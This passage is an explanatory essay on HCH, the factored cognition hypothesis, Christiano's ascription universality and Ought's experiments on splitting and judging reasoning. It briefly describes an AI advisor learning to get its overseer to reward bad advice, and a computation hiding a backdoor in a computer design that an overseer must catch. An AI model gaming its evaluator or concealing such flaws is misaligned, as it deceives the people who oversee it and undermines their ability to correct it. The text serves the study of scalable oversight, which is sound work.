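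Christiano calls HCHᴾ "totally different" from P's prediction of HCH, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose P is unreliable at multiplication. To predict HCH's answer to 351 × 5019, P has to predict the output of an ideal tree of perfect copies, which is presumably 1,761,669. In HCHᴾ, a human asks P for 300 × 5019 and 51 × 5019 and adds whatever numbers P returns. P then predicts what this human will write, including the effects of its own mistakes.

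Christiano expects HCHᴾ to make worse predictions in general, but it is easier to implement. A developer can have a person work with P, record what they write, and train P on it, whereas nobody can record HCH's output. Christiano draws the same contrast for reinforcement learning in his wiki version. An algorithm that maximised the score HCH would give its output seems much more likely to choose good actions than max-HCHᴬ, but conventional training can't produce it because there are no HCH scores to learn from.

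Harth's comment describes HCHᴾ as the limit of a sequence of stages. Stage 0 is P's learned prediction of the human, and each later stage comes from training on the stage before. The human presumably has to consult the previous stage, since otherwise each stage would only copy the last. Reaching HCHᴾ exactly is impossible because it would take infinitely many rounds of training. Zhu adds that a model trained this way doesn't have to use tree-structured reasoning internally.

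Max-HCHᴬ has the same trouble with fixed points. The algorithm advises the same human who scores it, so it could learn to give advice that leads the human to reward bad advice. Christiano has suggested that the human should sometimes work without the algorithm or consult an older version of it. Either measure gives the human a source of judgment that the current version can't influence.

Christiano writes that, in the best case, these systems would be as capable as the predictor, learner or market they use, and would also match the human's enlightened judgment, "e.g. as evaluated by HCH". They can't be more capable than those components. He didn't know whether they would be equally capable, but his intuition was that max-HCHᴬ probably could be and the other two probably couldn't. If HCH is the evaluator, the ideal tree is still the standard for judging its own approximations, even though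 nobody can consult it.

Christiano also saw a tension between the two goals. A guarded Hugh might refuse to act on any argument he can't check, and might ignore advice that seems designed to persuade him. The resulting system is more likely to reflect his interests but is less capable, because Hugh rejects good ideas as well as bad ones. A more trusting Hugh gets more out of the machine but is easier to mislead. Christiano left open whether a prudent human could avoid both problems. Since h is one of the two parameters, whoever sets up the tree has to decide how guarded Hugh should be before the tree can answer questions.

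## What does the factored cognition hypothesis claim, and why might it be true?

In Ought's strong wording, the factored cognition hypothesis is that people can solve any cognitive task by splitting it repeatedly until each piece is a self-contained, interpretable subtask that one person can do in about ten minutes. A cognitive task is one whose goal is to provide information or answer a question, such as solving a mathematics problem, analysing a dataset or summarising a story.

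A subtask is self-contained if someone can do it well without knowing the larger task it serves. If the larger task is a hard physics problem, the person working on a piece shouldn't need to see that problem, or even know it is about physics. "Interpretable" means that people can understand both the question and the answer. Ought was a little more cautious when it described its project as composing "small and mostly context-free contributions". The word "mostly" matters because a subtask that needs ten pages of background no longer fits into ten minutes.

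"Any task" can't include every question that has a true answer. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, gave the example of what Plato ate for lunch two days before he met Socrates. No tree of any size could find out, because no evidence of the meal survives. Rohin Shah, the first author of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, suggested that a correct answer might instead be one that accurately reports what humans would justifiably believe after a lot of time to reflect. The correct answer about Plato's lunch is then that nobody can know, perhaps with a guess based on what Greeks usually ate. This definition handles the example, but it makes the single reflective judge the standard again. The hypothesis becomes that a tree of people with ten minutes each would reach the conclusions that people would reach after long reflection.

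### How much of this does HCH need?

Factored cognition could be good enough for developers even if some tasks can't be split into small steps. If a system built from small steps can do most of the tasks people want done, about as well as systems trained with other methods, developers have no strong incentive to use those methods.

Shah instead thinks the safety argument needs something like the claim that a large team of copies of a non-expert could together be as capable as an expert, though the team doesn't have to reason as the expert does. He treats the comparison between HCH and one person thinking for a very long time mostly as an aid to intuition, which doesn't have to be literally true.

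It may also be enough if judging an answer can be split into smaller questions, even when finding one can't. Someone might need years to find a proof that others can check line by line in an afternoon. Similarly, a tree that could never have designed the particle accelerator might still be able to assess the design. Ajeya Cotra, in her summary of iterated amplification, says the question that has to split is "How good is the AI's proposed action?"

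Judging is the closest of these to what HCH needs as a standard of endorsement. The tree has to reach the verdict the overseer would endorse about what an AI system should do, but it doesn't have to discover new physics. It isn't enough for most tasks to split, because a definition has no other method for handling the rest. Expert-level ability isn't enough either, because two experts can agree on every fact about an accelerator and still disagree about whether the risk is worth taking. The tree also has to weigh the facts as the overseer would.

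Judging is also harder for HCH than the comparison with checking a proof suggests. The first node gets a question about the accelerator and has to decide what to ask. Even if the AI system supplies an argument for its design, someone has to think of the problems the argument leaves out, which takes some of the same insight as finding an answer.

### Buying a house with an army of copies

Cotra illustrates the case for splitting with a decision about where to buy a house. She would consider hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and compare the neighbourhoods on dozens of features, such as safety, walkability and price per square foot. With enough time, she would do all of this herself. With many copies of herself, she could have each one check a single feature of one neighbourhood. Another copy would combine the results into an overall judgment of that neighbourhood. Further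 copies would compare neighbourhoods in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and pass the winner up to her.

With 200 cities, 30 neighbourhoods in each and 24 features, the copies make 144,000 checks. At 15 minutes each, that is 36,000 hours, or about 18 years of full-time work. Comparing the 6,000 neighbourhoods then takes 13 rounds. No single step is difficult, and a copy can check walkability in one neighbourhood without knowing anything about the other 5,999.

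If each comparison in the tournament favours the better neighbourhood 95% of the time, the best one wins all 13 rounds only about half the time (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51). This may not matter much for a house, because a neighbourhood that beats the best one is probably nearly as good. A worse problem arises if the copies prefer A to B for its safety, B to C for its price, and C to A for its parks. The winner then depends on the order of the comparisons, and it isn't clear which neighbourhood she would endorse.

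The example also assumes she knows from the start which features matter. Someone who visits neighbourhoods in person might realise at the fifth one that they care about quiet much more than they thought, and then reconsider the first four. A copy that only looks up prices can't realise this for her. She could ask a copy "What might I be overlooking?", but that copy wouldn't have visited the neighbourhoods either. When a commenter said the example basically assumes problems factor, Cotra agreed.

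Rafael Harth gives a more general reason to expect problems to split: ordinary thinking already works this way. He asks readers to multiply 12 by 17 in their heads and write down every thought. They will probably write something like 10 × 17, then 2 × 17, then 170 + 34. Choosing a present for a friend also produces subquestions, such as what her hobbies are and what she has complained about. If thinking for a long time mostly consists of asking and answering smaller questions, the tree does the same thing across many nodes. But a single person chooses each question while remembering the earlier answers and everything they noticed along the way, whereas a node has only what somebody wrote down. Because of this difference, Harth is pessimistic about HCH even though he accepts the similarity.

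### Division of labour

People often divide large projects among themselves. When they build an electric car, one group designs the engine and battery, another designs the steering, and another tests the car for safety, and each group divides its own work further. In science, different people build the instruments, collect the data and analyse them. So perhaps people can also divide the question of whether to build an accelerator.

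The people in these projects know much more than a node does. The steering engineer knows that the steering is for a car, can ask the suspension team questions, and has years of training that the battery chemist doesn't. The copies in HCH all start with the same knowledge. Ought recognised that real collaborators usually all know the overall task.

Some workers are closer to nodes, such as a machinist who can cut a bolt from a drawing without knowing what the bolt is for. But somebody who understood the machine made the drawing, and in HCH, whoever made it would also have only 15 minutes. Workers in a car factory also find out quickly if the parts don't fit together, while a verdict about the accelerator may have no comparable test. The history of industry is good evidence that people can divide very large tasks, but weak evidence that they can do so when nobody understands the whole.

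### Why running any program isn't enough

The argument from computation doesn't rely on these analogies. A tree with pointers is computationally universal, meaning it can run any program. For example, Ought suggests that the copies could act out a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a tape of symbols, an internal state and a table of rules. Each copy of Hugh carries out one step. He looks at the symbol in the current square and the machine's state, finds the matching rule, writes the new symbol, moves one square left or right, and hands over to the next copy. He never has to see the rest of the tape, because each square has pointers to its two neighbours.

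Suppose that whatever experts do when they judge an accelerator is a computation. Then some program reaches the same judgment, and the tree can run that program one step at a time. Each step is about as self-contained as a subtask can be, for example "The symbol is 1 and the state is 7. What comes next?" This appears to establish the strong hypothesis with almost no further argument.

One difficulty is that the tree needs to get the program from somewhere. The program's existence doesn't help Hugh write it, just as the existence of a proof doesn't help a mathematician find it.

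The more serious difficulty is that the copies in the Turing machine haven't endorsed its output, because they are executing a program they don't understand. Each can vouch that he applied one rule correctly, but none has considered whether anybody should build the accelerator. The tree's answer is just the program's answer. If the program is the AI system under review, the system has approved its own design, even though a human did every step.

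This doesn't rule out mechanical work, since a person can understand why a procedure works without following every run of it. Suppose a node has its copies try every possible proof up to a certain length and check each line. The node then has good reason to accept a proof that passes, even though the search required no insight. But if its copies search for the argument most people find convincing, the node has much less reason to accept the winner, because the search may have selected for persuasiveness rather than correctness.

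Shah and Harth disagree about how much to rely on this kind of search. Harth excludes brute force when he asks what HCH can do, because he is interested in decompositions that make a problem simpler. Shah sees no reason to exclude it. A tree with 99 levels below the top, in which each node consults two copies, has about 10³⁰ nodes, and he doesn't expect reasoning on that scale to resemble an individual's. The tree's size isn't a problem for HCH as a definition, because nobody has to build it, but a person at a node who adopts a procedure still needs a reason to trust its results.

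### Knowing whatever the overseen system knows

Ought considered its wording of the hypothesis loose, and referred readers who wanted a precise version to Christiano's work on universality. Christiano wants a question-answering system to be better informed than any computation it oversees. He calls this property ascription universality, and considers his definition of it preliminary. He thinks that whether iterated amplification produces aligned systems depends largely on whether HCH has this property.

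The definition compares a question-answering system A with a computation C, which might be the AI system that designed the accelerator. To find out what A believes, we ask it. If we ask whether there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two) and A answers "probably, though it's hard to be sure", we count that answer as its belief.

C may not answer questions, so we have to interpret what it does. If C is a chess program, we might assume it is trying to win and infer what it believes about the rules, or assume it is trying to imitate a human player and infer what it believes about people. Christiano requires A to be better informed than C on every reasonable interpretation, where a reasonable interpretation is one that doesn't require us to do the hard thinking for C. Silly interpretations do little harm. We can say that a program for adding numbers has beliefs about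 what pleases God, but the program does no work that would make those beliefs accurate, so A can easily be as well informed.

Learning a true fact can make some estimates worse, so A can be better informed without all its estimates being more accurate. Suppose a die has landed on 2. Someone who knows nothing about the roll expects 3.5. If they learn that the number is even, they expect 4, which is further from the truth.

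Christiano therefore brings in an observer and asks whose estimates the observer would trust. Let E stand for the observer's expectations, E₁ for A's and E₂ for those we ascribe to C. E₁ dominates E₂, from the observer's point of view, if

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ. Here Φ is any reasonably simple piece of information about what A and C believe. The left side is what the observer expects X to be after learning Φ. The right side is what the observer then expects A's estimate of X to be. If the two are always equal, nothing the observer learns about C's beliefs gives a reason to depart from A's estimate.

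For example, suppose A gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and C gives 20%. An observer who learns both numbers should also give rain a 70% chance. If the observer would settle on 60% instead, C's forecast contains useful information that A missed, and the condition fails.

No fixed A can dominate every computation, because some computation will always be more sophisticated than A. Christiano therefore uses a family of systems, with a system A[C] for each computation C to be overseen. A[C] grows with C, and ideally is only slightly more powerful than C. The family is ascription universal if A[C] dominates C for every C.

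Christiano's example is a C that proposes a computer design with a hidden backdoor through which an attacker could take control. If the backdoor would work, A[C] will know about it, so an overseer who asks whether an attacker could take over the computer should hear about it. The clerks in the Turing machine may carry out every step of C's reasoning, but they can't answer a plain English question about the backdoor.

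The condition rules out any advantage that the observer could have expected C to have, but A[C] can still be fooled. For example, C might rely on an assumption that A[C] reasonably considers silly but that happens to be true. Somebody who tries a huge number of computations may eventually find a lucky one like this. Christiano handles this by treating the whole search as C, so that A[C] has to be better informed than the search as well.

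This standard would be hard to meet, especially if C finds a program by trial and error. Suppose C searches for an image classifier that works well on past images and then applies it to a new image. The classifier may respond to a curve that usually appears in pictures of dogs, though nobody knows why the method works. A[C] can't ignore the curve, because the classifier's past accuracy is evidence that the curve is informative.

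Christiano also considers a program that simulates a room atom by atom, with Alice and Bob inside it. On some interpretation, the program has detailed beliefs about Alice and Bob, and HCH has to recover these from facts about atoms. It could do this by searching for "bridging" hypotheses that connect the atoms to people. Christiano hopes this search wouldn't be much harder than the search for the simulation itself. He calls the discussion speculative and worries most about computations that work for no reason anyone can see. So ascription universality makes the question more precise, but it doesn't provide much evidence that HCH satisfies the definition.

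### Better informed according to whom?

The equation also depends on who the observer is, because it requires A to know whatever the observer knows. If the observer is certain of some fact, let X be 1 if the fact is true and 0 if it's false. The left side of the equation is then 1, so the right side must be 1 too. Since A's probability can't exceed 1, the observer must be certain that A is also certain of the fact.

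A commenter noted that this makes the condition impossible to meet for an observer who has thought of a random number and told nobody. Christiano accepts that universality is relative to the observer. A system that relies on Alice's judgment can't be universal from his point of view unless he believes Alice knows everything he knows. Similarly, a company's engineers might conclude that their AI system serves its users well, while users with different beliefs disagree. Christiano suspects a better definition would avoid this by saying what makes a belief justified, but philosophers have long worked on that problem without solving it.

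This matters for HCH because its nodes have little time. People can use some of their knowledge only on a large amount of material, such as an editor's sense that a novel becomes aimless halfway through. If each copy of the editor can read only two pages, the tree can't use that knowledge, so it can't be universal from the editor's point of view. Christiano would then evaluate the tree from a more limited point of view. He argues that if you would expect good outcomes from an AI system while knowing little chemistry, you should be fairly happy with it even if you know chemistry. The commenter wasn't convinced, and Christiano conceded that the argument risks being circular, because somebody still has to decide that the limited point of view is good enough.

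Dominance also concerns only beliefs. A tree could know everything the accelerator's designer knows and still weigh the risks differently from the overseer.

### Explanations and their last step

Harth's formal treatment starts from individual arguments. It defines an explanation of a statement s as a list of statements s₁, …, sₙ, plus the statement sₙ₊₁, "s₁, …, sₙ together imply s". Because the list includes this implication, anyone who disputes s has to dispute at least one statement on it.

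Every statement has a difficulty for a particular human, which measures how hard it is to verify rather than to understand. Harth sets the scale so that the human can verify a statement directly if its difficulty is at most 1. D₀ is the set of all such statements. D₁ adds every statement that has an explanation made up entirely of statements in D₀, D₂ adds those with explanations made up of statements in D₁, and so on. The union of these sets, D, contains every statement that repeated explanation can reduce to statements the human can verify directly.

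Harth applies this to an idealised version of debate, a method in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. The first debater gives an answer and an explanation, and the second picks one statement from the explanation. The first must then either explain that statement or stop and let the judge try to verify it. Harth proves that if both debaters are as capable as possible, an honest first debater can win with a correct answer exactly when that answer is in D. For an answer in D, whichever statement the second debater picks, the first can keep explaining until the judge can check the statement.

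One of his examples is a proof in linear algebra, which he splits into seven claims. One of them is that λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾. A judge can check this with school algebra, even if the rest of the proof looks like gibberish.

Harth has no similar theorem for HCH, because the nodes have to find the explanations themselves. Suppose a statement has 10,000 possible explanations, only one of them easy enough to use. A node that tries 100 at random has a 1% chance of finding it. The node could divide a list of all 10,000 among 100 copies, but in practice there is no such list. The standard proof that there are infinitely many primes takes any finite set of primes and shows how to find another prime outside it. Many people can follow this but wouldn't have thought to ask about it. Harth concludes that debate and HCH need different hypotheses, and for HCH he can only state the obvious one, that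 the tree correctly answers the questions in some set.

Even when the explanation is available, the formalism requires each branch to end in a statement that the human can verify correctly without dividing it further. Harth assumes this when he defines difficulty. He also points out that a statement is more than its words. Nobody can verify "y = a × b" without knowing what the letters stand for, and they may be defined much higher up in the argument. The last step can therefore be short and easy without being self-contained, so Harth's condition is weaker than Ought's strong wording.

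Even when each statement in a list is obvious, it can also be hard to tell whether together they imply the conclusion. When Ought (2020) asked people to judge single steps in arguments about film reviews, many steps still required complex judgments about how the evidence related to the claim. Sometimes the context needed to correct a misleading quotation was spread throughout the review, so a judge would have had to read all of it to check one step.

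## What happened when Ought had people solve problems in pieces?

From 2018 to the end of 2019, Ought tested the factored cognition hypothesis with real people standing in for the perfect copies in HCH. Participants wrote programs in ten-minute turns, answered reading questions by splitting them up, and judged arguments one step at a time. The results were mostly poor. Some failures came from splitting the work, and others from how Ought had set up the experiments.

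### Programming in ten-minute turns

Between September and November 2018, 103 programmers volunteered for an experiment called Relay. Each player worked on a problem for ten minutes and then handed over to a new player, who received only a shared document of notes and the code written so far. A chain of players ended when one of them computed the correct answer, which Project Euler, the website that supplied the problems, could confirm automatically.

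Project Euler's problems need some mathematical insight and then a working program. One asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. There are six ways for 5 (4+1, 3+2, 3+1+1, 2+2+1, 2+1+1+1 and 1+1+1+1+1), but more than 190 million for 100. A player might notice that the sums with no number larger than k fall into two groups, those that use k and those that don't, and that counting each group is a smaller version of the same problem. The next player could turn this rule into code without working out why it's true.

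Ought estimated that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem of this kind, and expected the relay to be much slower. The players began 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total, and solved four. The chains varied a lot in length, and the table gives the maximum time each could have taken at ten minutes per turn.

| Problem | Turns | Relay time, at most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
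| Prize Strings | 3 | 30 minutes | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | 1 hour 10 minutes | Unsolved, with significant progress |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | 2 hours 10 minutes | Wrong by 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | 6 hours 50 minutes | Unsolved |

Prize Strings took no longer than a person working alone might have taken, while Pandigital Step Numbers took more than four times the top of the solo range and still failed. Most problems got far less time than Pandigital Step Numbers. An earlier count by Ought lists 281 turns, or about seven turns and seventy minutes per problem. A person working alone, who never has to hand the problem over, sometimes needs more than seventy minutes, so many of the 36 failures may show only that players stopped too soon.

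The 41-player chain can't be explained this way. Its players were counting numbers in which neighbouring digits differ by one and every digit from 0 to 9 appears. Their program recorded which digits it had seen, but because of a mistake in one line it never recorded the first digit. It would therefore have treated 9876543210, a valid example, as missing a 9. The mistake survived until the last player. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and a long program, and ten minutes wasn't enough for both, so a forty-second player would have had the same trouble.

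But a better division of the work could have exposed the bug. Exactly one ten-digit number meets the requirements, so an earlier player could have left the self-contained task "Check that the program finds one ten-digit number." The buggy program would have failed this check because it would have found none.

Players worked out some strategies for themselves, and three seemed helpful to Ought. Players used tests for parts of a problem, and they spent part of a turn preparing for the next player, for instance by restating the problem more simply. They also kept a list of tasks that separated good next steps from ones that still needed to be made concrete. Over time, players began marking their notes with square brackets and strikethrough so that later players would know what to skip.

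One player later recalled opening ten-page documents that recorded everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. Reading them sometimes took the whole ten minutes. The same player made the most progress when somebody had already identified a small job. For example, one problem about primes needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a programmer can write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

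Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working alone on these problems, and it hadn't rigorously compared the two. Few players took enough turns to get used to the format. Ought found that people needed several attempts before they focused on helping the next player instead of making as much progress as possible themselves. Players also differed widely in skill, and some couldn't have solved these problems even with unlimited time, so it was hard to attribute any particular failure to splitting up the problem.

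A success was ambiguous too, because a strong player could ignore the notes and solve an easy problem in one turn. The relay would then count as a success without providing any evidence about factored cognition.

### Mosaic, Patchwork and the reading questions

Relay players all saw the original problem, so the experiment tested whether one person could continue another's work, but not whether people can do a piece well without knowing what it is for. To test the latter, Ought built software that shows each person a single question and not the rest of the tree.

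Mosaic, a web application by Ozzie Gooen and Andrew Schreiber, let people build trees of questions and answers with pointers. Patchwork, a text-based program by Ben Weinstein-Raun, was meant to lay the foundations for a later version of Mosaic, including support for several users and automation. At first, Mosaic couldn't distribute questions among users, and in the only trials, which were informal, a single person did every node. That person remembered the whole question while working on each part, so the trials couldn't show what happens when nobody knows the whole. Ought later thought it should have run basic trials with several people sooner, and that it had perhaps built Mosaic before it understood the concepts well enough.

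Automation here meant storing what a human did on a page and repeating it whenever the same page came up again. Derek Elkins developed Patchwork's successor, Affable, and used it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function. Ought reports that after he had worked through two small expressions by answering questions, the stored actions could evaluate every other expression, including ones that loop forever. But his answers amounted to the rules of an interpreter, and following such rules is the easiest kind of thinking to split up.

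Reading comprehension was a harder test. In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with Mosaic, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In six of the sessions, participants answered reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. They had 90 seconds per page in most sessions.

A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when participants worked on it in pieces. They solved only a few of the questions they attempted, though Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time. Ought hesitated to draw conclusions about the hypothesis, and said that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It also doubted that the sessions had reached the core difficulty of the problem.

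The sessions mainly changed how Ought ran experiments. The 90-second limit made people frantic, so Ought became more interested in limiting how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters. It also introduced "oracles", participants with full background information and unlimited time, who answered the subquestions that seemed least informative. This saves a lot of work, but a successful tree then supports the hypothesis only if the subquestions given to oracles would have been easy to split.

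Even when every participant wanted the group to succeed, they needed norms, for instance about whether a person who can't make good use of their remaining time budget should return it or spend it anyway. Participants proposed rules for such cases but weren't yet following them consistently. Copies of one person might settle these questions more easily because they have the same habits.

### Choosing between an honest and a malicious expert

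In March 2019, Ought switched from having people produce answers in pieces to having them judge answers in pieces, which it called factored evaluation. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives the size of the trees as one reason for the switch, since answering any question of interesting complexity took an enormous amount of work. Judging an answer can be easier than producing one, as with a completed Sudoku, and if experts or AI systems can already produce good answers, there is no need to reproduce their work. Factored evaluation also suited AI training, because a judge's choice between two answers provides a score to train on.

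Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, an edited 2019 talk, uses the example of deciding whether to have laser eye surgery. One expert advises against it because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. Another recommends it because over ten years it will pay for itself in avoided costs and saved time. The patient can't tell who is right, and the experts may care only about being paid for the answer the patient prefers.

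But the patient can read ten Reddit posts and check who correctly lists the factors discussed in them. A few such checks help the patient judge a harder question, which factors matter in general. That answer, together with a comparison of surgery and glasses on each factor, helps the patient judge the original advice.

The experiments replaced the patient with a judge who hadn't read a text and two experts who had. One text was a Wikipedia article about Project Habakkuk, a British plan during the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of wood pulp and ice. One expert said the project could have worked, and the other said it couldn't have. The judge could ask for the best argument that one answer was better, and then ask how strong that argument was. Each question went to a new judge, who saw only that question and the two experts' answers to it.

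In the version that Ought described in October 2019, the text was a music review and the main question was what the reviewer thought of the album. A judge could read at most 650 characters, or about 100 words, and ask up to six questions. One expert was honest and the other was trying to get a plausible but wrong answer accepted. Neither could misquote the review or lie about where a quote came from, but the malicious expert could otherwise say anything.

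By then, more than 60 participants were working a combined 150-plus hours a week on these experiments, but some trees never finished. In one extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments and 42 subquestions over more than two months without reaching a verdict on the main question. Ought responded with a version of the game in which the two experts agreed to explore a single path through the tree and concede everything else. This made the trees much smaller, but the result depended on the experts choosing the path that mattered.

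Skilled participants also made careless mistakes, which gave the malicious expert wins that had nothing to do with the method. Ought began to consider giving the same task to several people and letting them vote.

The most worrying result was that people didn't discover good ways to split the questions. Ought had hoped participants would find strategies as they tried to win. Many of the strategies they tried suited only music reviews or the rules of this game, and Ought's own staff struggled to do better. Christiano and William Saunders, a researcher at Ought, suggested that judges should always ask the experts for a procedure for choosing between the two answers, and then follow it. But a malicious expert can recommend a bad procedure, so another judge has to decide between the recommendations. Another idea was to have the experts write a complete argument in advance, in a standard format,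 for judges to check.

Ought thought none of these strategies was enough on its own, and wrote that it hadn't yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably. It planned to devise strategies in-house and test them on much smaller trees.

### Arguments about film reviews

The resulting experiment, which Ought reported in January 2020, used complete arguments written in advance. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to consider the claim at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false, and argued for it either way.

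Each claim came in three versions. At depth 0, a judge saw the claim alone. At depth 1, the expert supported it with quotes from the review. At depth 2, the expert supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotes. A second expert who had also read the review tried to undermine each step, but could use only further quotes, not explanations.

In a depth-2 argument, some judges saw a single subclaim with the quotes for and against it, and estimated as a percentage how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim, its subclaims and the rebuttal quotes, and estimated how likely the main claim was, assuming that the subclaims were true. No judge saw the whole argument, whereas in the usual form of debate between AI systems the judge can read the entire exchange.

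At least four people judged each step, and Ought took a chosen percentile of their estimates. For example, if four judges answered 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile would be 17.5%. A step passed if this number was above a chosen threshold. Ought then applied what it called a "weakest-link" rule, rejecting the claim if any step in the argument failed.

Ought built 51 arguments about 51 reviews and collected enough judgments to analyse 49 of them, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. There were 2,722 judgments: 826 at depth 0, 344 at depth 1 and 1,552 at depth 2. Depth-2 arguments averaged 4.2 steps.

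Three measures describe the results: precision (the share of accepted claims that were true), recall (the share of true claims that were accepted), and accuracy (the share of all claims classified correctly). Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, so for each depth it chose the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall with precision above 80%.

| Depth | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
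|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 rather than 49, so they apparently include the two arguments that Ought meant to leave out.

The perfect precision at depth 0 means little, because the method accepted only two claims. Judges who saw a claim without any argument gave a median estimate of 50% for true and false claims alike, and when they had to choose, they got 20 of 51 right. The arguments helped. The weakest steps also differed between true and false claims. When steps were scored by the 25th percentile, nine of the false claims had a step below 25%, compared with one of the true claims.

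It's much less clear that subclaims helped. The method classified 34 of 49 claims correctly at depth 2 and 33 of 51 at depth 1, so part of the gap in accuracy comes from the different totals. With so few claims, chance could typically move either accuracy figure by six or seven percentage points. Ought acknowledged that its results don't show whether the two depths differ. The comparison also favoured depth 2 because judges of the main claim could see up to 400 characters of subclaims plus 200 of rebuttal, while judges at depth 1 saw 200 characters of each.

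### How much the settings mattered

Ought chose the percentiles and thresholds after seeing the data, so the table shows the best that the method could have done on these arguments. At depth 2, the best settings were the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%, so an argument passed only if its lowest estimate from any judge was above about 23%. An average depth-2 argument received about 32 estimates, and a single low one could get it rejected. This is why the method rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

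Other settings gave much worse results. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, which look like more natural choices, precision fell to 0.60, recall was 0.50 and accuracy was 0.59. With the median estimate and a threshold of 75%, precision was again 0.60, but recall was 0.25 and accuracy 0.55. Rejecting every claim without reading anything would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

The settings mattered so much because judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and for most steps their average estimate was above 50% even when the expert had deliberately made a false claim. If an AI system were learning to satisfy such judges, its developers' choice of setting would matter a great deal, and they would have to choose without an answer key.

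Even the modest success may not carry over to other claims. The same Ought employees chose the claims and wrote the arguments, and they had instructions to choose claims that a depth-2 argument could support well. Some participants also judged several steps of the same argument. Ought avoided this where it could and excluded anyone who reported knowing too much, but its pool of participants was limited.

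### A false claim with good quotes

Ought examined the errors at the 25th percentile and a 50% threshold to see why judges went wrong. It counted nine false claims that passed (though the reported precision implies eight) and twelve true claims that failed.

One false claim was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The expert supported it with two quotes from a review, "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". Someone who read only these quotes would reasonably think the activists were teenagers. Other remarks in the review, such as that one of the activists is a college graduate, suggest that the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties.

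Let S be the claim, q the quotes and t the full text of the review. Ought describes such cases as ones where

P(S | q) > 0.6 but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

The claim is more likely than not given the quotes alone, but very unlikely given the whole review. The second expert knows this but has only 200 characters to show it. Sometimes 300 characters would be enough, but in other cases the evidence is scattered through a review of about 5,000 characters.

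A hypothetical example shows why a short rebuttal fails. Suppose the quotes make S 70% likely, and the review contains five independent remarks that would each be twice as likely to appear if S were false. One remark lowers the probability to 54%, so S still looks more likely than not. All five lower it to about 7%. A judge who sees the supporting quotes and only one remark reasons correctly from that evidence and still accepts a false claim.

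A person could easily have read the whole review in ten minutes. The tight character limit imitated a tree whose nodes work on something much longer, such as a library of physics papers, where evidence could also be scattered across more text than any single node can read.

In other cases the judge had the necessary evidence but missed a gap in the argument. One claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Neither established that the reviewer was glad about the politics, and in fact the reviewer was glad about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't explain the gap, because no quote from the review would show that a subclaim was missing.

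Ought thought that overlooked gaps like this contributed to eight of the nine errors, and that overly complicated steps also contributed to eight. It proposed, but had not tried, letting experts rebut with claims of their own and dividing the arguments further so that each step would be simpler.

Six of the twelve wrongly rejected claims depended on indirect or ambiguous evidence, often something that a review conveys without stating. Ought's example is a paragraph about a woman who puts up with one small cruelty after another, including a stranger spoiling the plot of her new book. The paragraph as a whole makes the film sound good, though no single sentence in it does.

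Mistakes by the experts who wrote the arguments contributed to eight of the twelve, and in five cases it wasn't clear that the claim was true. Three of the wrongly accepted claims weren't necessarily false. So the answer key was uncertain for some claims, even though the questions were only about a film review.

### Why Ought moved on

Ought wanted to show that accuracy improves with depth, and hoped eventually to judge claims about whole collections of books, but it ended the experiments instead. Evans (2020) announced the results in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai asked in a comment whether this was the final update. The results didn't seem very conclusive to him, and he noted that Ought had talked about further experiments but hadn't given any more updates.

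Ought later said it had wrapped up its work on factored evaluation at the end of 2019. It then built Elicit, which began as a tool for judgmental forecasting, which relies on human judgment because there isn't enough data for a statistical model. Forecasters already split questions into parts. For instance, a company deciding whether to spend $10 million on advertising can forecast its revenue with and without the advertising. People would do most of the reasoning at first, and Elicit would gradually suggest more of it for them to accept or reject.

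Ought did not reject the hypothesis. In *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020), it still expected that machines would probably need factored cognition, factored evaluation or debate to reason better than people do, but called all of these "yet unproven approaches". Christiano also kept supporting Ought, giving $900,000 of the $3.8 million in donations it announced after the film-review report. Ought later turned Elicit into a research assistant and built tools that split work among language models.

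In 2022, Ought explained more fully what had been wrong with the experiments. Choosing the right task had been about as hard as choosing the right method. When an experiment failed, Ought often couldn't tell whether the method didn't work or a simpler task would have tested it better. The findings seemed brittle and dependent on assumptions about the task, so they might not apply to any system people would use. Building a product gave Ought a definite set of tasks and a way to find out whether it was helping anyone.

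### How much small trials can show

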